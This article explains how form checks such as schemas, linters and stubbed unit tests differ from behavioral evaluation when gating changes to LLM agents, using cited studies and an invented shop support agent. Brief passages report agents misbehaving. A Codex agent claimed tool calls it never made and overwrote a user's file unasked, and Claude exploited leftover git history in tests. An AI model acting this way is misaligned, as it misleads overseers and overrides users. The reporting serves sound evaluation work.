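# Syntactic Validity Checks and Behavioral Evaluation as Gates on Changes to AI Systems

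## Changes to an AI system and the two kinds of gate

An AI system built on a large language model consists of the model and the text files, settings and ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and changing them requires training the model again. Developers can edit any of the other parts in minutes, and these routine edits change what the system does. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a change to a prompt, a model or an interface can affect behavior that developers had already accepted. A change that worsens something that worked before is called a regression.

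Developers try to stop regressions with gates, which are checks whose results decide whether a change may go live. One kind of gate checks that the edit is well-formed, meaning that the file parses, the required fields are present, and the surrounding code still runs. The other kind runs the changed system and grades what it does. It is harder than it sounds to tell which kind a given check is, and the difference matters a good deal because the first kind takes almost no compute while the second requires running the model.

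### What a developer can edit without retraining

Many of these systems are agents, programs in which the model selects a step, calls a tool such as a database lookup, and uses the result to select the next step.

The most familiar part of an AI system to edit is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. It may be a single paragraph, but in large deployments it is more like a collection of separate parts. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents of Nubank, a financial company. The text that reaches the model includes general instructions, "routines" (procedures written for human staff, turned into ordered steps), reply templates and tool descriptions. The team versions each part separately so that it can edit one routine without changing the rest.

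A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a short header with a name and description, followed by free-form instructions. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its installed skills in its system prompt. The model opens a skill's full SKILL.md if the skill looks relevant, and opens any attached files later. A one-sentence description therefore determines whether the model reads the full instructions.

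Configuration covers the settings outside the prompt text that alter behavior: the model version, tool permissions, caching rules, and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort sets how much thinking the model does on a task. More thinking generally improves output but means longer waits and heavier usage, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A new model version counts as configuration even though it brings different weights, because the company running the agent does no training and may edit only a single line. Gupta and colleagues put model upgrades through the same evaluation as prompt edits.

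The last part is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and handles its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together. For example, code that trims old messages from a conversation determines what context the model has for its next reply, even though an engineer might class that code as ordinary software.

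The boundaries between these categories are loose, and some companies blur them on purpose. The system described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) assembles prompts as it runs and reads its tool settings from configuration, so LinkedIn can update either without releasing new code. This is convenient, but it also means that a change in behavior can reach users without going through the team's process for code changes.

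### From draft to rollout

Suppose a developer rewrites one line of a skill and saves it as a new version. The old version stays available, and automated checks run on the files. The skill standard comes with a validator that checks that the header is valid and the name follows the rules. Services such as AppConfig, Amazon's tool for distributing settings, can check configuration. AWS's *Understanding validators* describes attaching up to two validators to a configuration, each either a schema (a list of permitted fields and values) or a small program. If the data fail validation, the deployment does not go ahead.

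Next a colleague, or increasingly a model, reads the edit, and then the changed system may run on a set of test tasks. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) built a procedure at NVIDIA, described in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, that orders these steps by the resources they use. Structural checks run on every changed skill. A model scores the skill on demand or where a team has enabled scoring. Live runs happen when the skill comes with test tasks, when a reviewer asks for them, or on a schedule after a model update. Each team also chooses whether a poor score blocks the change or only produces a comment, in which case the check is not a gate.

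At Nubank, a new version moves on only if it scores at least as well as the current version on test conversations. It then goes to 1–5% of traffic while staff monitor satisfaction, error rates and the share of customers who end up with a human agent. This is called gradual rollout, where a team releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic and 24 to 48 hours of monitoring for a prompt change. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a more cautious variant, the shadow deployment, in which the new version processes live requests and the team logs its answers without showing them to users.

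If the numbers fall, the team rolls back to the previous version. This is easy when the change is a sentence in a prompt, but harder when the edit depended on other changes, such as a rebuilt search index. For this reason, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats the whole recorded configuration as the thing to restore. Gradual rollout lets the team observe real behavior, but customers run into the failures, so there is a strong case for finding them earlier.

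### The test that separates the gates

Here is the test: does the verdict depend on what the changed system does when it runs with its real model?

If a check's verdict does not depend on what the model does, it is a form check. Form checks include schema checks, linters (programs that flag errors and bad style in code or text), security scanners, and software tests that replace the model with a stand-in. If the verdict does depend on what the model does, the check is a behavioral evaluation, which means running the changed system with its real model on a set of tasks and grading what it does. The grader is the rule, program, person or model that scores a run. In Anthropic's illustrative refund task, the graders look for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a database entry showing that the refund went through. To judge an edit, a team can make a paired comparison by running the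 old and new versions on the same tasks and analyzing the difference task by task.

If it is unclear whether a check is a form check or a behavioral evaluation, one test is to consider what would happen if the model inside the changed system, and only there, began to answer every request with gibberish. A form check would give the same result as before, while a real behavioral evaluation would fail.

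A software test that replaces the model with a stub, a fixed, prewritten reply, is a form check, even though it runs code. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use such stand-ins to isolate the code under test from outside dependencies and keep the result repeatable. If the stub reads "call the refund tool for order 5521", the test can confirm that the harness makes that call, and it would catch a broken parser. It would not catch a bad system prompt, because the stub returns the same reply even if a developer replaces the whole prompt with unrelated text.

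Document review by a model is harder to classify. A language model reads the edited file and scores its quality, but nobody runs the changed system. In the review that Kevin and colleagues use, one criterion is called "trigger simulation". The judge predicts whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the skill, given its description, but doesn't run an agent to find out. The same team's live evaluation does, giving an agent the request and checking the log to see whether it opened the right SKILL.md. Document review therefore counts as a form check, since it doesn't observe the changed system's behavior. It still deserves its own name because the judge reads for meaning, unlike a linter, and because the scores depend on which model is judging. When the team rotated three judge models over 145 skills, the strictest and the most lenient differed by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

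A check that uses recorded replies is probably the easiest kind to mistake for behavioral evaluation, since a real model wrote the replies. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has a "mocked" mode that reruns the recorded command and serves the model's old replies from the file. Those replies predate the edit, so they act as a stub, and this too is a form check. How much a replay can detect depends on which parts run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that lets a developer serve some steps of a recorded run from the file and execute the others with new code. The paper takes six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, and seeds the repaired tools with 192 small faults. Replaying every step from the file caught none of the faults, because the tools' code never ran. Replay that executed the tools caught 51, including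 every fault that let the original unsafe action through. Both replays were form checks, since simulated replies stood in for the model throughout the experiment. If a real model answered at one of the live steps and the verdict depended on its answer, the same tool would be carrying out a behavioral evaluation, though one that starts from a single recorded situation.

Replay has a more basic problem with prompt edits, because a recorded reply to the old prompt is no evidence about the new one. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that files each recorded reply under a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the entire request, including the system message. When a developer edits the prompt, the hash no longer matches, and by default the system calls the model again, which seems like the right design.

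In the last hard case, a schema check on live output is a behavioral evaluation, even though it appears to check only form. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives a schema for the replies of a model that routes requests. Each reply must contain a route label, a confidence between 0 and 1, a yes or no on escalation, and a list of policy violations. If the real model writes those replies under the edited prompt, the verdict depends on what it writes. In the experiments of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, additions to a prompt changed how well the model kept to strict JSON, the data format that such schemas describe.

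Syntactic validity is only a small part of behavior. A reply can contain all four fields and send the customer to the wrong department, and a reply that lists five policy violations is as valid as one that lists none. *LLM Readiness Harness* includes an example in which measured violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12 after an edit removed a policy reminder from a prompt. A gate has to grade the contents of the replies to detect that increase.

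A linter can also be either kind of gate, depending on where its input came from. It is a form check when it runs on a skill's script before release, and a grader when it runs on code the agent has just written. Anthropic lists linting, type checks and security scans among the graders for agents that write code.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

Much of the confusion between the two gates comes from the word "semantic". AWS promises that a validator will ensure that configuration data are "syntactically and semantically correct". AWS's *Validator* (2019) goes further, offering a check that the configuration "functions as intended". However, the validator's input is the configuration data. One of the sample programs accepts a value only if it is a prime number. This check goes beyond syntax, so "semantic" is a fair word for it, but it does not involve observing the application's behavior.

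Hasan and colleagues use the word for something else. In their story of a smart-home assistant, a user remarks that it is too dark to read, and the assistant used to turn on the lights. After an unannounced update to the model it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on. They call this "semantic drift". The developer's own files are the same as before, so no reading of them, however intelligent, would reveal it. (There is even a third, looser use: the "semantic" mode of *NovaFabric* compares the text of replies by similarity, and its documentation concedes that this is not a comparison of meaning.)

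In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared contradictions found in skill files with failures at runtime. They audited 575 skills for contradictions, such as a document that describes a feature the script lacks. Part of the audit used language models to look for "semantic conflicts" between files without running anything. Manual review confirmed 1,182 contradictions. The researchers then built 49 tasks around individual contradictions and ran three models on each, once with the original skill and once with a repaired one. The repair raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents had read the skill in 97% of runs, so a failure to read it does not explain the differences. Haiku failed after following the flawed instruction in 30% of runs, compared with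 12% for DeepSeek, which often recovered. Reading the files was a good way to find contradictions, but it could not establish how much harm each one would do, because that depended on the model using the skill.

### An invented example: the shop's support agent

The following case is invented, and simple enough to carry through different kinds of edit. An online shop runs a support agent that answers customers by chat. It has a system prompt, one skill for refunds and another for delivery problems, and tools that look up an order and pay out a refund. Its reasoning effort is set to high. In one week the shop's developers make three edits:

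- The system prompt gains the words "be brief".
- The description of the refund skill changes from "Processes refunds and returns for online orders" to "Processes refunds for online orders".
- Reasoning effort goes from high to medium.

All three are valid. A system prompt is free text. The skill standard requires a description of 1 to 1,024 characters, and the shorter sentence meets that rule, as the longer one did. The standard also recommends keywords that help an agent recognize relevant tasks, but it doesn't require them. "Medium" is a permitted value.

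The instruction "Be brief" might have exactly the effect the shop wants. Long-winded support agents are a nuisance, and later versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent had explicit length limits. But because the instruction doesn't specify what to cut, the agent might also leave out the return deadline, or skip the question that would have shown it had the wrong order.

The change to the skill matters when a customer writes "I'd like to return these shoes" without mentioning a refund. The model may well open the skill anyway. If it does not, it will give a polite but possibly wrong answer based on general knowledge of how shops handle returns, even though the skill file is intact and contains the correct procedure. A customer who asks for a refund by name would notice no difference.

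Lower effort should make replies faster and cheaper, and it may not reduce quality on simple questions like "where is my parcel?" But the agent might do worse on rare, difficult cases, such as a customer returning two of five items when a discount code applied to the whole order and one parcel is still in transit. If the agent gets those cases wrong a little more often, the average over all conversations will hardly change.

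In the spring of 2026, Anthropic shipped edits much like the first and third to its coding agent, Claude Code, and reverted both. The shop also released all three of its edits in the same week. If complaints go up, it will have to work out whether one edit caused them or two did in combination.

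## Schema checks, linters and software tests

All three of the shop's edits were valid, so every form check would have passed them. What each check does with a file determines how much that should reassure the shop.

### From parsing to unit tests

The first check is parsing. A parser reads a file character by character and tries to build a structure from it. In JSON, the structure is a set of named fields with values. If a comma or closing brace is missing, the parser stops and reports the line. A system prompt has no grammar, so there is little to parse except where the harness treats the prompt as a template and fills in placeholders such as the customer's name.

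Schema validation then checks the parsed structure against a schema. Suppose the shop keeps its agent's settings in a JSON file and writes this schema for it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["model", "reasoning_effort", "refund_limit"],
  "properties": {
    "model": {"type": "string"},
    "reasoning_effort": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "refund_limit": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
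  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This file passes:

```json
{"model": "support-model-2", "reasoning_effort": "medium", "refund_limit": 100}
```

This one fails:

```json
{"model": "support-model-2", "reasoning_effort": "med", "refund_limit": "100"}
```

The failing file parses, but the validator reports two errors. "med" is not one of the three permitted values, and the quotation marks around 100 make it text where the schema requires a number. A human reviewer could easily miss the quotation marks. A Python harness that later compared a refund amount with the text "100" would crash in the middle of the refund.

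The last line of the schema forbids unknown fields. It is easy to leave out, and omitting it causes the most trouble when a field is optional. If reasoning effort were optional and a developer typed "reasoning_efort", a schema without this line would accept the misspelled field, and the harness would use its default effort without reporting an error.

A schema only excludes the mistakes its author thought of. The misspelled model name "suport-model-2" passes if the schema only requires a string. A refund limit of $10 also passes as a valid number, but if the shop meant $100, a customer with a broken $40 kettle is wrongly refused a refund.

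Linters do for program code roughly what schemas do for settings. A linter parses the program into a tree and compares the tree with a set of rules, without running anything. Say the refund script defines "amount" but has "ammount" on a line that handles a rare case. Python raises no objection until that line runs, perhaps weeks later with a customer waiting. A linter finds the error in about a second, because no line defines the misspelled name. Other rules target habits that tend to hide bugs, such as an error handler that catches every error and does nothing. Those warnings are sometimes wrong, so teams switch rules off or mark exceptions. (There are linters for prompts too.)

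Secret scanners look for passwords and access keys that somebody has pasted into a file. Many providers issue keys in a fixed format, which a scanner can find by pattern. To find other keys, it can flag strings that look random, usually those whose entropy is above some threshold. A string's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of its characters that are character i. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0, a string of eight different characters has an entropy of 3, and long random keys tend to have a higher entropy. Both methods would probably miss the password "kettle2026", and the entropy check might flag a harmless file fingerprint.

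Secret scanners are useful for agent projects because agents often hold keys to several services at once. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found a risk of credentials leaking through configuration in 155 of them, for instance because a tool could read the environment variables that held the keys. These were risks to review, not confirmed leaks.

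Unlike the other checks, unit tests run code. A unit test sets up a situation, calls one piece of the program and compares the result with what the developer expects. Hasan and colleagues give a typical example. The function under test requests an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, from OpenAI's service. The test intercepts the network call and supplies a saved reply from a file. It runs the function on the words "Panda emoji" and checks that a result came back, that the result includes a model name, and that the list of numbers isn't empty. The test would fail if a developer broke the code that unpacks the reply, but because it uses a saved reply, it would still pass if the real service returned nonsense.

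### How much a pass settles

Form checks are fast. Hasan and colleagues say a traditional unit test runs in milliseconds, so a team can run thousands of them on every edit.

These checks are also repeatable. Running the same checker on the same file gives the same result, unless a badly written test depends on the clock or the network. When a form check starts to fail after an edit, the developer can look for the cause in the edit without first asking whether the failure was due to chance. Developers testing a live model do have to ask, because its replies can vary from run to run even at a low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words).

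Form checks are conclusive about the properties they cover. If a settings file passes a schema that requires the refund limit to be a number from 0 to 100, the limit is in that range. A unit test is conclusive only for the inputs it uses, so a test that refunds $40 correctly does not show whether a $400 refund would work.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) extends the method to whole agent runs. The tooling records every step of a run in a trace and feeds the harness fixed replies in place of the model's, and assertions check the trace automatically. The paper reports quicker diagnosis of failures and higher test coverage in its case studies, but its evaluation is qualitative, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

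### One test, two prompts

Here is a unit test that the shop might have for its refund process, in simplified Python:

```python
def test_refund_reaches_payment_tool():
    model = StubModel(reply='{"tool": "refund", "order": 5521, "amount": 40}')
    payments = FakePayments()
    agent = SupportAgent(prompt=read("system_prompt.txt"),
                         model=model, payments=payments)

    agent.handle("My kettle arrived broken. I'd like my money back.")

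    assert payments.log == [(5521, 40)]
```

With the old prompt, the harness reads the prompt file, joins the text to the customer's message and passes both to the stub, which returns its fixed reply. The harness parses the reply and calls the refund tool, the fake payment service logs $40 for order 5521, and the test passes.

Then a developer adds "be brief" to the prompt. The stub receives the longer prompt but ignores it, so the test passes again.

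With a real model M, the reply is r = M(p, m), where p is the prompt and m is the customer's message. For given harness code, the verdict is a function V(r) of that reply. The stub always returns the same reply c, so the verdict is V(c), which does not depend on p. It also does not depend on reasoning effort or the description of the refund skill, because both affect behavior only through the model.

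There are exceptions where the harness itself processes the text. If an edit damages a placeholder, the harness may be unable to build the prompt, and the stubbed test will rightly fail. A developer can also write a snapshot test, which compares some text with a saved copy. Hasan and colleagues found snapshot tests, for all kinds of content, in 5.3% of the test functions they sampled from agent frameworks and 0.5% of those from applications. A snapshot test on a prompt fails after every edit, good or bad, until somebody updates the saved copy, so it is reasonably good at catching accidental edits but can't show whether a deliberate edit is an improvement.

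### Rice's theorem and bounded models

People often invoke Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, to explain why reading a program can't establish its behavior. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) cites earlier work that applies the theorem to censoring model outputs and to determining whether a model is aligned.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, so two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

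To prove this for refunds, suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it ever orders a refund above $100. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then orders a refund of $200. The new program orders that refund if P finishes, and never reaches that step if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P finishes on x. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property.

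This limits tools that analyze software, but it doesn't apply well to the shop. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, the theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every program but leaves open whether someone can settle the question for a particular one, and the shop has only one agent. The theorem also doesn't cover every question about how a program runs. A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* mentions the question of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which can be decided by running the program and counting the steps.

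The more serious problem is that the proof relies on programs that may run forever. A deployed language model processes at most a fixed number of tokens (chunks of text, often about a word long), does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each, and stops at an output limit. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that semantic properties are decidable by trying every case if programs must stop within a set number of steps and have finitely many possible states. This holds even when the model chooses tokens at random, because there are finitely many possible replies and a computer can calculate the probability of each.

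Agents are a less clear case, because an agent calls its model repeatedly and may write and run its own programs. But *Measuring Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. If each tool also has a time limit and memory is capped, the whole run is finite too.

A computer could therefore determine in principle whether a bounded agent will ever order a refund above $100, but the number of cases makes this impractical. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible customer messages of only 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a trillion messages per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁹. Most of the possible messages are gibberish, but plausible English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, which still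 gives about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible messages of 100 letters. Trying them all at the same speed would take about three times the age of the universe, and this counts only single messages, without any conversation or order data.

Having too many possible inputs to test does not rule out proving something about all of them. Type checkers establish facts about every possible input to a program without trying any, because programming language designers included rules that make such reasoning possible. Nobody designed the weights of a language model to allow this, so proving how a model will behave on every input is infeasible with current methods. This is a weaker limit than undecidability and could in principle shrink.

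Amer and colleagues draw the same boundary for guardrails, the filters that inspect a model's outputs. They first assume that the model can produce any finite string. Under that assumption, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a string breaks the policy. Without such an algorithm, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings. They note that exact enforcement remains possible when outputs are bounded. They also stress that their theorem sets no lower bound on the average error, so a filter might be right nearly all the time even where perfection is impossible.

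Another reason to drop Rice's theorem from this debate is that it doesn't favor either gate. It rules out every algorithm that would always answer correctly, including one that first runs the program on a million test inputs. If it counted against form checks, it would count equally against behavioral evaluation. The simple argument from the stubbed test does separate the two gates. Two prompts can get the same verdict from every form check and still produce different behavior, so those verdicts can't be used to distinguish them.

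Developers can sometimes make a rule testable by moving it out of the prompt and into code. If "never refund more than $100" appears only in the system prompt, a syntactic check can confirm little more than that the sentence is there. If the refund tool itself rejects larger amounts, a unit test can call the tool with $101 and confirm the rejection, regardless of what the model might write. More generally, according to Amer and colleagues, a monitor that can see and stop each action before it happens will exactly enforce any policy that consists of a list of harmful actions. Dai and colleagues describe tests of this kind in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The tests check that the software blocks prohibited sites, that login text inside a web address doesn't defeat the block, and that password fields are removed from the page data. This approach works for rules about actions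 that code can recognize, but not for rules such as "Ask a follow-up question when the order is unclear."

### What developers test

Hasan and colleagues collected 15,964 test functions from 39 open-source agent frameworks and 110,891 from 439 applications built on such frameworks. They sampled 377 and 382 of these functions, respectively, and manually identified which part of the system each function tested.

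About 1% of the tests targeted prompts. About 5% targeted the model in both the framework and application samples, compared with 24–30% in earlier research on conventional machine-learning software. Tools and related components, such as parsers and databases, accounted for 29.7% of tests in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. According to the abstract, tools and workflows together receive over 70% of the testing effort. In the detailed results, the share is 65% in frameworks and 75.6% in applications, for four groups of components that also include logs, outputs, time limits and configuration. By either count, most tests target components that behave predictably. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to test what they can control and observe, which seems sensible because a model's answers may change from one run to the next.

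The exact share is uncertain because 1% amounts to only a handful of functions in each sample. The study also counted only Python functions in files whose names begin with "test_", so a team that keeps its prompt evaluations in a spreadsheet, a separate service or a folder called "evals" would appear to have none.

The review by Dai and colleagues suggests that this is common. They checked whole repositories for the presence of each kind of test. Of the 157 projects, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests, 95 (60.5%) had tests aimed at security or safety, and 78 (49.7%) had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing. So about half the projects have something that resembles behavioral evaluation, even if prompts are nearly absent from the unit tests. But because the review recorded only presence, a benchmark script that someone ran once counts as much as one that runs on every edit.

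Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, a web page or document contains text meant to hijack the agent. Some of these tests were also form checks. One project's tests confirm that a fixed header comes first in the prompts for its sub-agents, that the other parts keep their order, and that the code rejects suspicious file paths. These properties are useful, but the tests can pass without a model producing any output, so they don't show whether an injected instruction would work.

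Even in the harness, where developers concentrate their tests, much of the code that handles model output can go untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents and traced which harness code depends on the model's output, directly or through intermediate steps. This code, which parses replies, dispatches tool calls and decides whether to continue, made up 22% of the lines on average. Existing tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of the branches, the alternative paths at each decision.

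A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it, so Xiong and colleagues also measured the mutation score. A tool plants a small fault in the code, called a mutant, and runs the test suite. If a test that passed before now fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught. Suppose the shop's harness contains the line "if amount > 100: refuse()" and the tool changes ">" to ">=". A test that refunds $40 runs the line but passes either way, so it misses the mutant. A test that refunds exactly $100 catches it. The highest possible score is often a little below 100%, because some mutants don't change what the program does.

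On average, the ten agents' tests caught 33.6% of the planted faults. Scores ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, which automates data-science research, to 70.9% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. All ten projects replace the model with stand-ins in their tests, so using stand-ins doesn't by itself explain the difference. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build realistic replies for different situations, along with fake models that simulate whole exchanges. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with 851,000 lines of code, scored 53.2%. It also has many stand-ins, but its developers assemble them case by case.

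Xiong and colleagues also read 700 of the decision points in this code. Tests exercised every outcome at 26% of them, some outcomes at another 25%, and none at the remaining half. Coverage was best where the possible values are explicit. Tests fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, which usually follow a schema, but only 14% of decisions about orchestration, such as which sub-agent acts next. A test has to recreate a lot of earlier history to reach an orchestration decision.

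### The case for better software tests

Given these numbers, one could reasonably argue that it is too early to discuss behavior, because many agent failures are ordinary bugs in the harness that better software tests would catch. Dai and colleagues make the same point, citing tool arguments that are parsed wrongly, settings that don't persist, and file operations that return the wrong result.

Xiong and colleagues have good evidence for this view. They built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write unit tests for harness code. It prompts the model to follow each component's requirements for its input data and lets it look up the relevant definitions. HarnessTester's tests exposed 43 of 250 bugs that developers had fixed in the ten agents. Two leading general-purpose test generators, used for comparison, exposed 2. Without the help on input requirements, HarnessTester exposed 15.

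The figures of 43 and 2 could understate or overstate how well the generators would do in ordinary use. The researchers kept only bugs that no existing test could expose, which made the set harder than a random sample, but they also told every generator which function or class contained the bug, which a developer wouldn't know. HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 bugs, and 7 of its 50 apparent finds were false alarms. The whole experiment cost $77.58, or $1.80 per bug found, which seems reasonable despite these errors.

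The more persuasive result is from current software, where HarnessTester ran on up to 100 functions in each codebase and found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the paper came out. One bug was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and keys from its saved history. The code handled plain text and simple lists but skipped lists inside other lists, so a key in a nested list was saved to disk in readable form. A unit test with an invented key found the bug. A secret scanner that reads source files before release would have missed it, because the key enters the history only when the agent runs.

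*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of what share of failures are such bugs. Chen and colleagues took bug reports from the public trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, and kept 3,037 that had drawn enough discussion to analyze. The bug depended on a specific response from the model in only 255 of these, or 8.4%.

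The other 2,782 include network and streaming problems, so not all of them were harness bugs that a unit test could have caught. The selection probably also favors harness bugs, because a crash that hits everyone attracts comments, while a slightly worse answer often goes unreported. The trackers are also for shared tools, so nobody would use them to report a problem with the shop's refund prompt. Still, 8.4% is low enough that a team with poor software tests should probably improve those tests first.

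Software tests are useful even for the 255 bugs. In one CrewAI report, the model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The harness filled in an empty value, the tool tried to read it as text, and the user got a raw Python error. Once developers know about that reply, they can put it in a stub and reproduce the failure every time. In a Gemini CLI report, the model wrote a good commit message (a note describing a code change) that contained backticks, which the command shell processed as an instruction, deleting the words between them. A stub can reproduce that failure too. Developers merged fixes to the harness for 62 of the 255 bugs, most often for unexpected tool arguments like these.

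The largest group, 108 of the 255 cases, is harder to handle. In these cases the agent appeared to work normally but produced a fluent, wrong result with no error message. This happened in 54 of the 67 cases triggered by a model ignoring its instructions. In one Codex report, the agent said it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request, but the harness had no record of these tool calls. A stub could replay that false account, and the harness would correctly display it like any other reply.

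Users and developers don't always agree on where to fix such problems. When Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, the user proposed that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. This check would have been ordinary code that a unit test could cover. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this approach, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

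## How a behavioral evaluation reaches a verdict

The developers of Qwen Code CLI, an open-source coding agent, run functional tests on its releases. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that some releases passed these tests even though the agent had become less effective or less efficient. The project had no automated check on how well the agent did its work, and more functional tests would not have provided one. The paper doesn't claim that the lack of such a check alone caused the declines.

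A team that wants to catch such declines has to decide what counts as acceptable, which tasks to run, who or what grades the results, and how good the results must be to pass. Any of these decisions can change the verdict.

### Defining acceptable behavior

"The agent should handle refunds well" is too vague to grade. The shop might instead write that the agent confirms the customer's identity before any refund, pays the correct amount, tells the customer when the money will arrive, and hands the case to staff if it can't find the order. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a task. If two of the shop's managers disagree about whether to refund a customer who missed the return deadline by a day, a score on that task is mostly noise until they settle the policy.

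The definition should also cover omissions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, counts an answer as a factual failure if it contradicts an authoritative source or leaves out something a competent expert would consider necessary. By that standard, the shop's "be brief" edit fails when a reply about returns omits the deadline, even if every sentence in the reply is true.

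Even a careful definition of success can be wrong. In one flight-booking benchmark task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### Choosing tasks and running both versions

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures, a great start for a young project, because early edits tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs more, and how many depends on the smallest regression the team wants to detect. Suppose the shop has 200 tasks: 120 from ordinary chats, 50 from past failures, and 30 in which the agent should refuse or do nothing, such as when a customer asks for details of a neighbor's order or just says thanks.

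Those 30 are easy to forget. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that the model should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. A test suite that only rewards searching encourages edits that make the model search for almost everything. Zhou adds requests outside the product's purpose. For example, an assistant for clinical research software fails if it recommends a treatment, even if the recommendation is medically correct.

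With ordinary code, developers can often run only the tests that an edit affects, because tools record which tests run which lines. But as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. "Be brief" could alter any of the 200 replies, so the shop should run every task.

The old and new versions should then differ only in the edit itself. They need the same tools, the same starting database and, if a second model plays the customer, the same instructions for that model. The shop should also run the old version again instead of reusing last month's score, in case its model provider has changed something since. Each run should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of file changes) left by earlier runs.

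### What each grader can see

An exact check compares the output with an expected string or number. This works well for a route label or a refund amount, but badly for open-ended replies, because one input can have many valid outputs (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*). An exact check can also reject a correct number because it is rounded. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, where one grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After fixes to this and other faults, and with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

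A program can also inspect the end state. If the agent writes "I've refunded your $40" but never calls the refund tool, a grader that reads only the reply may accept it, while a program that checks the payment database will find no refund. Anthropic generally prefers to grade the result rather than the path, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. The identity check is a reasonable exception, since a correct refund to an unverified stranger is still a failure. These programs also have bugs. METR, an AI evaluation organization, found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models lost points for following the instructions.

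Model judges assess qualities that code can't easily measure, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. The judge receives the conversation and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

Human ratings are still the standard for checking other graders, though human raters are slow and expensive and often disagree. That disagreement has made model judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared model judges with pooled human ratings on three benchmarks, which included code summaries and commit messages, and made a matching comparison for individual people. People did better overall than the model judges on all three.

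### How model judges err

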